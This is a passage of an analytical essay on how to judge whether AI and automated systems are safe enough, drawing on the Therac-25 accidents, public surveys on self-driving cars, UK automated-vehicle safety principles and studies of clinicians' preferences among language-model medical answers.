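| "I can't tell its alert from the engine alarm." | Evidence on usability | Repeat the bridge trials with both alarms |
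| "We switch it off in harbour." | A check on assumptions about use | Correct the side-claim about operating conditions |

"I'm happy with it" can support a claim that crews will keep the lookout switched on, but not the claim about the miss rate.

### Should one report be able to stop approval?

A company could adopt an asymmetric rule, under which a credible report of failure stops approval until somebody resolves it, but general satisfaction among operators cannot replace a missing test. The main argument for this rule is that one confirmed event proves that a type of failure exists, whereas forty satisfied operators may never have met the conditions that cause it. A wrong approval is also worse than an unnecessary inquiry, because it can kill people rather than just delay a product.

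One objection is that a single miss does not show that the lookout is unfit, because a lookout exactly at the bound would miss three hazards in 30,000 encounters on average. An ordinary miss should therefore be added to the count of misses, and only a report that points to an untested condition or a faulty assumption should open a defeater.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose the lookout would prevent one collision a month and an inquiry takes two months. If there is a 10% chance that the report is right, and the defect would cause 30 collisions, waiting prevents three collisions on average but allows two that the lookout would have prevented. At 5%, waiting prevents 1.5 and still allows two. The rule is therefore easiest to defend when the existing arrangements are already fairly safe.

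People could also abuse the rule. An officer who fears losing their job to the lookout could block it with a false report, and managers could discourage honest reports because each one is so expensive. Letting a credible report stop approval only for the conditions it concerns reduces these problems. A credible report should be first-hand, specific and checkable, but the person making it should not have to explain the cause.

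### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the manufacturer, had removed some of the hardware protection found on an earlier model and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, but left out programming errors. Clinics then began to report injuries.

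| Date and clinic | What happened to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta | A woman said the machine had burned her, and the clinic's physicist asked whether the beam could come on without being spread out | Said that this was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton | A woman had burning and swelling after the display read "no dose" and the operator repeatedly restarted the beam | Blamed a switch, without reproducing the fault |
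| December 1985, Yakima | A woman developed striped reddening of the skin | Said that no malfunction or operator error could have caused it |
| March 1986, Tyler | A man felt a shock and burning, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" | Said that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler | A second man was burned, with the same message | Reproduced the fault once the clinic's physicist had explained how |

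Under the asymmetric rule, the Marietta patient's injury would have opened a defeater in June 1985. She had no marks at first, but within about two weeks she had matching burns on her chest and back, which suggested that something had passed through her body. AECL could then have closed the defeater only with evidence. The Hamilton accident happened seven weeks after the one in Marietta.

But opening an inquiry would not have been enough. AECL did investigate at Hamilton, and after changing the switch system it announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, although it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. The staff at Yakima considered whether a heating pad had caused the stripes, but an X-ray showed that the pad's wires did not match them. They still ruled out the machine, partly because of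 the claimed improvement. At Tyler, an independent firm found no electrical fault, which ruled out one explanation but left the injury unexplained. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April, and four days later the machine burned the second man.

The rule should therefore let assessors close a defeater only if the evidence explains the report or an independent safeguard makes the danger harmless whatever its cause. The earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler accidents, but its protective circuits stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses.

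The Tyler operator helped to solve the problem by remembering that she had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and corrected it quickly. She and the physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through her keystrokes until they could produce the message at will. The overdose occurred only if the operator finished the correction within about eight seconds. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

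Satisfaction with the machine could not have replaced that test. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. Even if each had received 20 treatments, those 10,000 accident-free treatments would support only a claim that the overdose rate was at most about 1 in 3,300 treatments. Operators had also complained that entering data took too long, so AECL let them copy values by pressing the return key, and this shortcut played a part in several accidents.

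The Therac-25 case is good evidence that dismissing true reports can be disastrous, but it does not show how often such reports are false, because Leveson and Turner chose a machine already known to have injured people. Stopping its use could also have harmed patients who needed treatment. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that routine use stop, but allowed treatment where a patient's need outweighed the risk.

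### Handling false alarms

Frequent false alarms can teach operators to ignore real ones. One therapist reported that a Therac-25 produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At Tyler, the operator saw "Malfunction 54" and pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did, while the first patient was trying to get up. The lookout's assessors should set a limit on false alerts in the requirements and make dangerous faults look different from trivial ones.

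Mistaken reports from officers could also keep the lookout out of service. If officers made one mistaken report per 10,000 encounters, a fleet of 500 ships with a million encounters a year would produce 100 of them. If each report suspended the lookout across the fleet for four days, the suspensions would add up to 400 days. Assessors can avoid this by checking the recording before they suspend the lookout, which might settle most reports within a day. While a report about low sun remained open, the company could post a second person on watch in those conditions. It would need to withdraw the lookout completely only if the failure could kill someone and nobody could predict when it might happen again.

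When many reports are open, assessors must choose which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues start with doubts about the reasoning, then take those that might force large changes. They rank the rest by adding the probability that the doubt is right to the gain in confidence if it is wrong, then dividing by the effort needed. The team can give the three factors different weights. With equal weights, the doubt about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38, and the doubt about the ignored shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85.

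This formula could have put the Therac-25 reports near the bottom of the list. AECL thought an overdose impossible, so it would have entered a probability close to zero, and the fault took great effort to reproduce. The formula also has no term for the severity of the harm. Assessors should rank reports by severity first, and someone other than the developer should estimate the probabilities.

A closed report should stay on file, because a later report may change how it is interpreted. Yakima's staff had attributed the striped burn to "cause unknown", and recognised it as an overdose only after a second patient developed similar stripes in 1987. Reports from other clinics could have alerted Yakima's staff sooner, but AECL had told them that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

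## What level of risk the public accepts

The tests and the safety case take the lookout's required bound as given, but choosing it is a value judgement. The two classic ways to find out what risks a society will accept are to infer the answer from the risks people already run and to ask people directly.

### Inferring the answer from behaviour

The American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records in 1969 to estimate how much risk the public accepts. Starr assumed that the number of deaths the public tolerates follows a consistent pattern, one that lasts long enough to guide decisions about new technology. After estimating the risks and benefits of activities such as mining, driving and flying, Starr suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. An activity with twice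 the benefit could therefore be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

The lookout's officers chose to sail on a cargo ship, but the crew of a fishing boat ahead did not choose to meet it. Taken literally, Starr's ratio would make a risk of 1 in 1,000 to an officer as acceptable as a risk of 1 in a million to the fishing crew.

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities, risk rose with about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would justify 64 times the risk, but that curve rested on only three usable points. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio between them could not be fixed at 1,000. Some of the data depended heavily on Starr's assumptions.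 For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, while Otway and Cohen estimated no more than about $100 based on the industry's output.

The main objection is that taking a risk shows acceptance only if the person knew about the risk and had a reasonable alternative. Even perfect accident records would not contain either fact. Starr read the spread of the car as a judgement that driving had become safe enough. Otway and Cohen point out that car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold, so people may have just become able to afford cars.

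### Asking people directly

In 1978 a team led by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The participants generally thought current risks were too high. If their answers reflected their values, society had not already reached the acceptable balance between risk and benefit that Starr hoped to find in the records.

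The main objection to asking people what risk they accept is that they bear no consequences for their answers. A respondent can demand much safer cars without paying for them or giving up driving in the meantime. Many people also have trouble with very small probabilities, and may not feel much difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Both problems would affect how the lookout's officers answer when asked the highest number of misses they would accept.

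### Four to five times as safe as what?

Driverless cars are a good case for comparing the two methods, because researchers have often asked the public about them and the risk of ordinary driving is well known. The most quoted answer comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which first appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2018. Its 499 respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. They were a convenience sample from Tianjin, China, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

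The researchers calculated that figure from people's ratings of risk; no respondent named it. They randomly assigned 239 people to answer about human drivers and 260 to answer about self-driving cars. Each person read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with different frequencies, and rated each risk as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. For each group, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who found each frequency easy to accept or fully acceptable. They then used the curves to find the death rates that the same share of each group would accept, and divided one by the other.

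In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and compared the answers with actual death rates.

| Road deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that half of respondents accept from human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Rate that half accept from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Actual rate at the time | 188 | 85 |

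In both Korea and China, half of the respondents accepted a rate for self-driving cars that was between a fifth and a quarter of the rate they accepted for human drivers. The rate they accepted for human drivers was far below the real one, so self-driving cars would have to be about 38 times as safe as human drivers actually are to satisfy half of the Korean respondents, and 376 times as safe to satisfy half of the Chinese respondents.

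Inferring accepted risk from people's behaviour gives a much higher figure than asking them. By Starr's reasoning, Chinese road users accepted 188 deaths per million, because they kept using the roads. When surveyed, half said they would accept no more than about a ninetieth of that. A regulator who took the stated figures literally would have to ban human drivers. The ratio between the two groups' answers is more believable than the absolute figures, because whatever leads people to understate the risk they will tolerate probably affects both groups.

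The ratio was also higher for deaths than for injuries. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, it was 4.7 for deaths and 2.4 for injuries in China, and 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries in South Korea.

As a check, the team told another 120 young Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. These participants found its risk as acceptable as an earlier group had found the risk of an ordinary taxi. This suggests that a fivefold improvement is enough. A smaller improvement might also be enough, but nobody rated a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

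### What British respondents would ride in

The consultancy DG Cities ran a British survey with a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports how many of them would be willing to use an automated vehicle at each level of safety.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful human driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
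| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Willingness rises steadily with the level of safety, so there is no single level of risk that "the public" accepts. A government would first have to decide what share of people it wanted to satisfy, and about a quarter were unwilling even at the highest safety level. These figures also cover only personal use. Someone may refuse to ride in a driverless car but still think it should be legal, and cyclists are exposed to the risk from these cars even if they never ride in one.

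The same respondents guessed how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Suraci adds that 92% guessed too low. This error makes the answers about relative safety harder to interpret. A respondent might want driverless cars to be as safe as human drivers, but believe that human drivers kill or seriously injure 11,402 people a year. Cars that reduced the true toll to that number would be 2.6 times as safe as human drivers. "As safe" could therefore refer to either the real rate or the one the respondent imagined, and we cannot tell which from the survey.

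Suraci sees people's low guesses about the danger of the roads as an opportunity for campaigns that would raise support for automated vehicles. Correcting these guesses is worthwhile in itself, but it may not raise support. A person who learns that the roads are more dangerous than they thought could conclude that driverless cars are urgently needed, or that such cars should have to be much safer than today's drivers.

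### Discomfort is not a mistaken estimate

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). It found that 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

Pew did not ask anyone to estimate a crash rate, so the 71% does not show that most Americans are wrong about Waymo's crash record. A passenger can believe that a driverless car crashes less often than a taxi and still dislike having no control over it, or having nobody to turn to when something goes wrong. Passengers also face dangers that a crash rate does not include. One response to a British call for evidence, summarised in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), described two men in the United States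 who stopped a driverless car and harassed the woman inside for several minutes.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues help to separate feelings from beliefs. The researchers asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, and said that the ride was as safe as the average for all human drivers. On a scale from 1 to 10, fear averaged 4.0 for the human driver and 6.3 for the self-driving car. An experiment with 273 Korean students gave similar results. When the self-driving taxi was described as five times as safe, students trusted its driving about as much as the human driver's, but their fear was still higher for the self-driving taxi (5.4 compared with 3.5).

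Fear can therefore persist even when people are told that the machine is much safer. Whether they believe such statements also matters. The students with the equally safe car trusted its driving less, although they had just read that it drove as safely as the average person, so some of them probably doubted this. In the team's analysis, this lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance of risk, while fear mattered more for willingness to ride. The team did not vary trust independently, so the analysis cannot prove that trust was the cause.

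Pew also found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. The riders made up 5% of the sample. A company selling rides might argue that a single trip is enough to make people comfortable.

The gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could exist even if riding changed nobody's mind. In a group of 1,000 adults with Pew's percentages, about 67 would be extremely or very comfortable, and 20 of those, or 30%, would have taken a ride. About 3% of the less comfortable people would have taken one. The whole gap would exist if comfortable people were already nine times as likely to try a driverless car, which is plausible for a service that people choose to use. Riders are also more likely to live in or visit the few cities with driverless taxis, where they see the cars every day. To find out how a ride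 affects comfort, Pew would have to survey the same people before and after it, and ideally offer free rides to a random half of them.

### Eighty-four people and an expert

Surveys collect the opinions people already have, which may be based on very little information. In a deliberative study, participants receive information, question an expert and discuss the subject before researchers record their views. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports the findings of a deliberative study that the British government commissioned on the safety standard for automated vehicles.

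The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads will be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act gives no crash rate for a careful and competent driver.

The researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a rural community in Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants talked about road safety, watched a video, questioned an expert and heard about the proposed standard. They then worked in groups to sort cards describing road scenarios, considered a journey to hospital, and sorted kinds of evidence by how useful they would be. They also completed one online survey in the week or so before the workshop and another in the week or so after.

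| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before (87 answers) | After (84 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 33 (38%) | 61 (73%) |
| Not sure | 39 (45%) | 14 (17%) |
| No | 15 (17%) | 9 (11%) |

Most of the change came from fewer people being unsure. The share who agreed that the standard could apply to both humans and machines also rose, from 55% to 89%.

Many workshop participants had assumed that "careful and competent" meant an ordinary driver, until the organisers showed them a graph that placed it well above the average. The researchers say that participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. The 73% therefore reflects support for a standard explained as a high one, and most people who read the phrase in a news report will not have seen the graph.

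Even after the explanation, participants disagreed about what "careful and competent" meant. In the Stirling workshop for non-drivers, some thought it should mean the best 5% of drivers, while others thought half of all drivers already met the standard. Some rural drivers preferred "safe and competent", and one urban driver wanted "exceptionally careful and competent". People who vote for the same phrase can want very different crash rates, so the study measured agreement on wording better than agreement on a level of risk.

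People also disagreed about how many casualties were too many, even after they had all seen the same figures. Those who already thought well of British drivers found the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, and those who thought badly of them found it high. A few did change their minds. One person in the rural group for non-drivers saw the figures, thought about the constant accidents on a nearby main road, and decided that most drivers could not be careful after all.

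Participants described good driving as anticipating hazards, leaving space and adjusting to the weather, and seldom mentioned casualty rates unprompted. When they judged the road incidents on the scenario cards, they rarely accepted an excuse and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. One urban non-driver disagreed, saying that society gives human drivers some leniency after an accident and should perhaps do the same for automated cars.

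#### The evidence they trusted

In the final survey, participants chose the one type of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle was safe.

| Type of information | People choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world crash and injury data | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in rare or difficult scenarios | 8 |
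| Clear explanations of how the system works | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

The top answer, an independent auditor, concerns who presents the evidence, and the auditor would still have to look at crash data, scenario tests or something else on the list. Participants distrusted information from manufacturers and did not want them to mark "their own homework". They also asked for video of the vehicles in difficult situations, although a well-chosen video is weak evidence of a failure rate. Some admitted that they might never read the published data but would be reassured to know that others could.

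#### What the study can support

The researchers state that the 84 participants were not a representative sample and recommend a larger survey to test the results. They recruited only 11 rural non-drivers, partly because of the journey to the venue, so the people with the worst transport may be among the least represented. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the facts, the discussion, the graph or a wish to please the organisers.

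DG Cities helped run the workshops and Suraci co-wrote the report, so this study and the 2024 survey are not fully independent. In both, support grows when people expect automated vehicles to be safer than ordinary drivers.

### How the government used these views

The government published its draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. It lists ten principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, and interacting safely with other road users.

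In the paper, the workshops and 80 responses to the call for evidence helped the department choose which behaviours to list. For evidence that automated vehicles can be safer than the average driver, the department used Waymo's crash record and a study of insurance claims, while noting that both were about one company in another country. This division between public views and crash data is sensible, because the public has little basis for estimating failure rates.

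The department expects that vehicles that show the right behaviours will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers, and that roads will become safer as a result. This link between behaviour and safety is only a prediction, and an assessment of behaviour could easily miss a rare but deadly fault.

#### Why the standard did not go higher

According to the Department for Transport's summary, some respondents to the call for evidence thought the standard was too low. They argued that it implies accepting today's casualties, ignores the advantages of machines that never tire, and may not win public support. Others called it realistic, or warned that a higher standard would raise costs and delay the vehicles' arrival. Of the 80 responses, 65 came from organisations, including 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle or technology companies, so counting responses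 would not measure public opinion.

The Department for Transport kept the "careful and competent" standard for several reasons. It argued that careful and competent driving is already better than average, because the average includes drunk, distracted and careless drivers. Nobody had defined a higher standard, and many of the behaviours suggested for one were also suggested for "careful and competent". A stricter British rule might also add to the requirements of a planned United Nations regulation and delay vehicles that could prevent casualties.

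The regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe would create common rules for approving automated driving systems. Manufacturers would have to provide a safety case, run a safety management system and report on their vehicles' performance in service. The systems would have to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Countries had not yet adopted the regulation when the consultation opened, and the department expected it to take effect in early 2027 if they did.

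The objection that a higher standard has no definition is weak, because the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The argument that a higher standard would delay the technology is stronger. Liu and colleagues describe work by the policy researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Starting early could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years, partly because the cars would improve with experience. Liu and colleagues reply that early crashes could frighten people away from the technology, which would reduce the number of lives saved, but neither side can be sure how the public would react.

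The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain would be too small to show whether a vehicle met it, for the same statistical reason that a clean test of the lookout takes so long. Crash rates also differ between types of road, and casualty figures become available only after the vehicles are in use. But participants in the workshops had asked for something measurable, and the researchers had recommended robust outcome measures. The draft leaves such measures to later monitoring, on which the government must report every year.

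One of the principles says that developers who compare a vehicle with human drivers should use data representing British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's benchmark of average drivers would not qualify.

### Why fewer deaths may not be enough

Another principle is that automated vehicles should improve road safety for all, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues for such a rule, treating a lower overall rate of harm as the starting point for acceptable safety, and thinks the industry is wrong to present it as the only requirement.

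In Koopman's main thought experiment, every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings outside schools, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Far more schoolchildren die than before, in crashes that any decent driver would have avoided. Koopman expects the public to reject this outcome and thinks they would be right to do so.

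As a second, less extreme example, suppose passengers in robotaxis never die, but the cars kill three times as many pedestrians as cars do today. Pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to about 22,500, but because no passengers would die, that would also be the total, still far below 40,000. Travel would be safer for people who could afford the rides and more dangerous for people on foot.

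Koopman would require a vehicle to meet several separate requirements, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. The vehicle should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars. It also should not add substantially to the risk of any identifiable group, break traffic law without good reason or have unresolved safety defects. Koopman would count deaths per person as well as per mile. If automated cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile but led people to travel 30% further by car, deaths would rise by 4%.

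The examples show convincingly that a total can hide an unfair distribution of harm. They are weaker evidence of what the public would accept, because Koopman is guessing how people would react. The British call for evidence gives the guess some support, since 85% of the 59 people who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. But in the first example, keeping the cars off the road until they stopped at school crossings would mean 30,000 preventable deaths for every year of delay. Koopman accepts that meeting the other requirements may mean saving fewer lives at first, but does not say how many fewer would be acceptable.

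The lookout's bound has the same weakness as a national death toll. Suppose 5% of the hazards it encounters are small fishing boats. A lookout that never missed anything else could miss 1 in 500 of those boats and still miss only 1 hazard in 10,000 overall. If the company had asked only its own officers what risk they would accept, the bound might have seemed strict enough, because a collision with a small boat rarely sinks a cargo ship.

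The assessors could set a separate bound of 1 in 10,000 for small boats, but they would need about 30,000 encounters with small boats without a failure. Small boats make up 5% of all encounters, so the whole fleet would need about 600,000 encounters, which would take a little over seven months of service.

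## Whether preference can serve as a safety standard

Suppose the shipping line gives its officers a month with each of two lookouts and installs the one more of them prefer. It skips the test of 30,000 encounters because it assumes that professionals whose lives depend on a lookout will pick a safe one. Preference is then the safety standard, and a system counts as safe enough if the people who use it, or bear its risk, choose it.

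### The case for preference

The argument for using preference as a safety standard rests on two moral premises and a factual one. The moral premises are that people who bear a risk should decide whether to accept it, and that experts have no special authority over values. The factual premise is that skilled users notice quality, so their choices favour safe systems.

Both moral premises have official support. A public guide to nuclear risk on the website of ONR, the British nuclear regulator, says that final judgements about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone" but belong to the people who bear the risk. According to teaching material from The Open University, scientists should measure risks, and society as a whole, with no privileged group, should decide which are tolerable.

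Both sources address what level of risk is acceptable, not whether a system meets it. The nuclear guide adds that the people who bear a risk are entitled to the best technical advice about it, which would be pointless if their preference determined the size of the risk.

Experts can be wrong about facts too. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for a non-expert, the chance of an expert mistake may be a dominant part of the risk, so a wide gap between expert and public opinion does not prove that the public is irrational. A fishing crew that distrusts the developer's figures may therefore have good reason to refuse the lookout. The crew's distrust is a good reason to run independent tests, but it does not provide more accurate figures.

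The argument therefore depends on whether skilled users notice how safe a system is. They quickly notice some things, such as whether an alert is audible from the chart table, but a month at sea is too short to reveal rare misses. Most officers would see no miss from either lookout and would have to choose on other grounds.

Medicine is a fairer test of the premise because a doctor can read an AI's entire answer and may recognise dangerous advice before anyone acts on it.

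### Clinicians' choices between medical answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) compared the answers that clinicians preferred with the answers they judged harmful. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between pairs of answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The team counted scores of −2 (dangerous or materially misleading) and −1 (notable problems) as failures.

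The team used the choices to calculate a Bradley–Terry score for each model. The gap between two models' scores gives the probability that clinicians will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero means even odds, and the gap of 1.52 between the top and bottom models means a probability of about 82%. The table shows the three most preferred models and the three least preferred.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
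|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The clinicians' favourite model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while their second least preferred model failed in 6.8%. Based on the scores, clinicians would choose the favourite over that model about 79% of the time.

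The study does not show that clinicians prefer dangerous models. Its conclusion contrasts the favourite's 18.0% failure rate with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model", but that model ranked second in preference. One chart gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. This would mean that preferred models failed less often if the team measured preference by score, where higher is better, but more often if it used rank, where 1 is best. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores and failure rates gives −0.06, which is practically no relationship. With only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

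#### Individual choices

For 5,168 comparisons, the team had complete scores for both answers from the clinician who chose between them.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored worse | Chosen answer scored no better |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available criteria. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that many preferences provide no positive evidence of safety.

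The same figures can also be read more favourably, because the 46.0% for harmlessness consists of 4.0% contradictions and 42.0% ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally harmless has to choose on other grounds. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. However, a tie can also mean that both answers are dangerous, in which case the preferred answer is dangerous too.

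Individual choices agree well with safety scores, but the ranking of models does not. A likely reason is that the models were assessed on different mixes of cases. Clinicians in each specialty chose which models to assess, and the difficulty of the cases varied widely. Answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) failed on harmlessness or accuracy 89.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for answers about endocrinology.

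In an invented example, one model answers 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, failing on 2% of the easy and 25% of the hard, or 4.3% overall. Another answers 100 easy questions and 900 hard ones, failing on 1% of the easy and 20% of the hard, or 18.1% overall. The second model has the higher overall failure rate, but it is safer on both kinds of question and should win the comparisons. In the real study, the preferred model received no questions with images, so ECGs cannot explain its 18.0% failure rate, but difficult written cases might.

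#### Surface features

The team also measured how well different features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices, using pseudo-R², a measure of fit. Safety features (accuracy and harmlessness) scored 0.551, surface features (length, clarity and completeness) scored 0.588, and signs of refusing or referring the patient elsewhere scored 0.0002. Surface features make up 51.6% of the total and safety features 48.3%.

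The data do not support as clean a division between surface and safety features as these shares suggest. All the features together score only 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate figures, so surface and safety features mostly explain the same choices. Clinicians also rated completeness and clarity themselves, and an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

#### What the study can support

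The safety scores are clinicians' judgements and do not record what happened to any patient. The same clinician scored the answers and chose between them, so liking an answer may have raised its harmlessness score. Clinicians agreed only moderately about harmlessness, and less about accuracy. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

The text and tables are also inconsistent in places. The main table lists 12 models instead of 13. The text says that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness, but every average in the table is positive. Another table gives harmlessness failure rates of 22.0% for short cases and 36.9% for long ones. Both are higher than the worst model's 18.0%, which would be impossible if the two tables were based on the same answers.

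The case-mix problem does not change the fact that clinicians scored nearly one in five answers from their preferred system as failures on harmlessness. They may prefer a system because it is better than the available alternatives, but it must still meet a required safety bound, even if every alternative is worse.

Newer studies still have this difficulty. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinicians compared GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the medical tool OpenEvidence separately on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Separate comparisons are more informative than one overall choice, but a win on accuracy still means only that clinicians thought one answer was more accurate than the other.

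### What people say they want and what they reward

Clinicians' reasons for preferring one AI answer over another suggest that safety is only part of what they consider. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians who entered their own questions and chose between two models' answers. Only 153 preferences came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

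Wu and colleagues' scores changed little when they adjusted for length, lists, bold text and similar features (the correlation between old and new scores was 0.96), so formatting alone does not explain the ranking. But they acknowledge that a persuasive wrong answer could still win. GPT-4o came near the top of their ranking and led in imaging-based medicine, winning 16 of 24 comparisons. The clinicians in Elhassan's study ranked it last and marked 53.3% of its ECG answers as failures. The two studies used different questions, so both results may be right. A model can also win comparisons in a field where all the models do badly.

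Using preference as a safety standard assumes that skilled users agree. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) describes a study in which eye doctors chose between case reports by an AI system called AMIE and reports by the cases' human authors, without knowing which was which. Consultants preferred the AI's report 36% of the time, fellows 55% and residents, the most junior, 67%. Consultants may have noticed faults that the residents missed, or they may have liked reports that resembled their own. As a group, the doctors scored the AI higher on all five quality criteria, so we cannot assume that the consultants were right. A shipping line comparing two systems could likewise get a different result depending on whether it asked captains or junior officers.

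People who sincerely put safety first may still rate AI answers more highly for other qualities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses data on 1,396 people who said how much they valued various qualities in AI answers and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average, they gave safety an importance of 80.5 out of 100. When they rated answers to the same question on a scale from 1 to 100, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, while a similar increase in cautionary phrases was associated with only 0.05 more.

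The participants in the study by Chen and colleagues may still have been sincere in their concern for safety. Cautionary phrases had almost no relationship with how safe they thought an answer was, so counting those phrases is a poor way to measure safety. Participants who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. This links priorities to perceptions, which can be mistaken. Longer answers, for example, seemed more factual. The participants were paid online workers rating models from late 2023, so the exact weight people give each quality may have changed.

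Officers could make the same mistake with a lookout system that draws a neat box around every wave. It might seem more vigilant than a plainer one but miss more buoys.

### Why a weighted score can approve an unsafe system

A company might try to compromise by scoring each lookout from 0 to 1 on preference and on safety, then averaging the two scores. Suppose the required safety level is 0.7.

| Lookout | Preference | Safety | Average | Meets the safety requirement? |
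|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | No |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | Yes |

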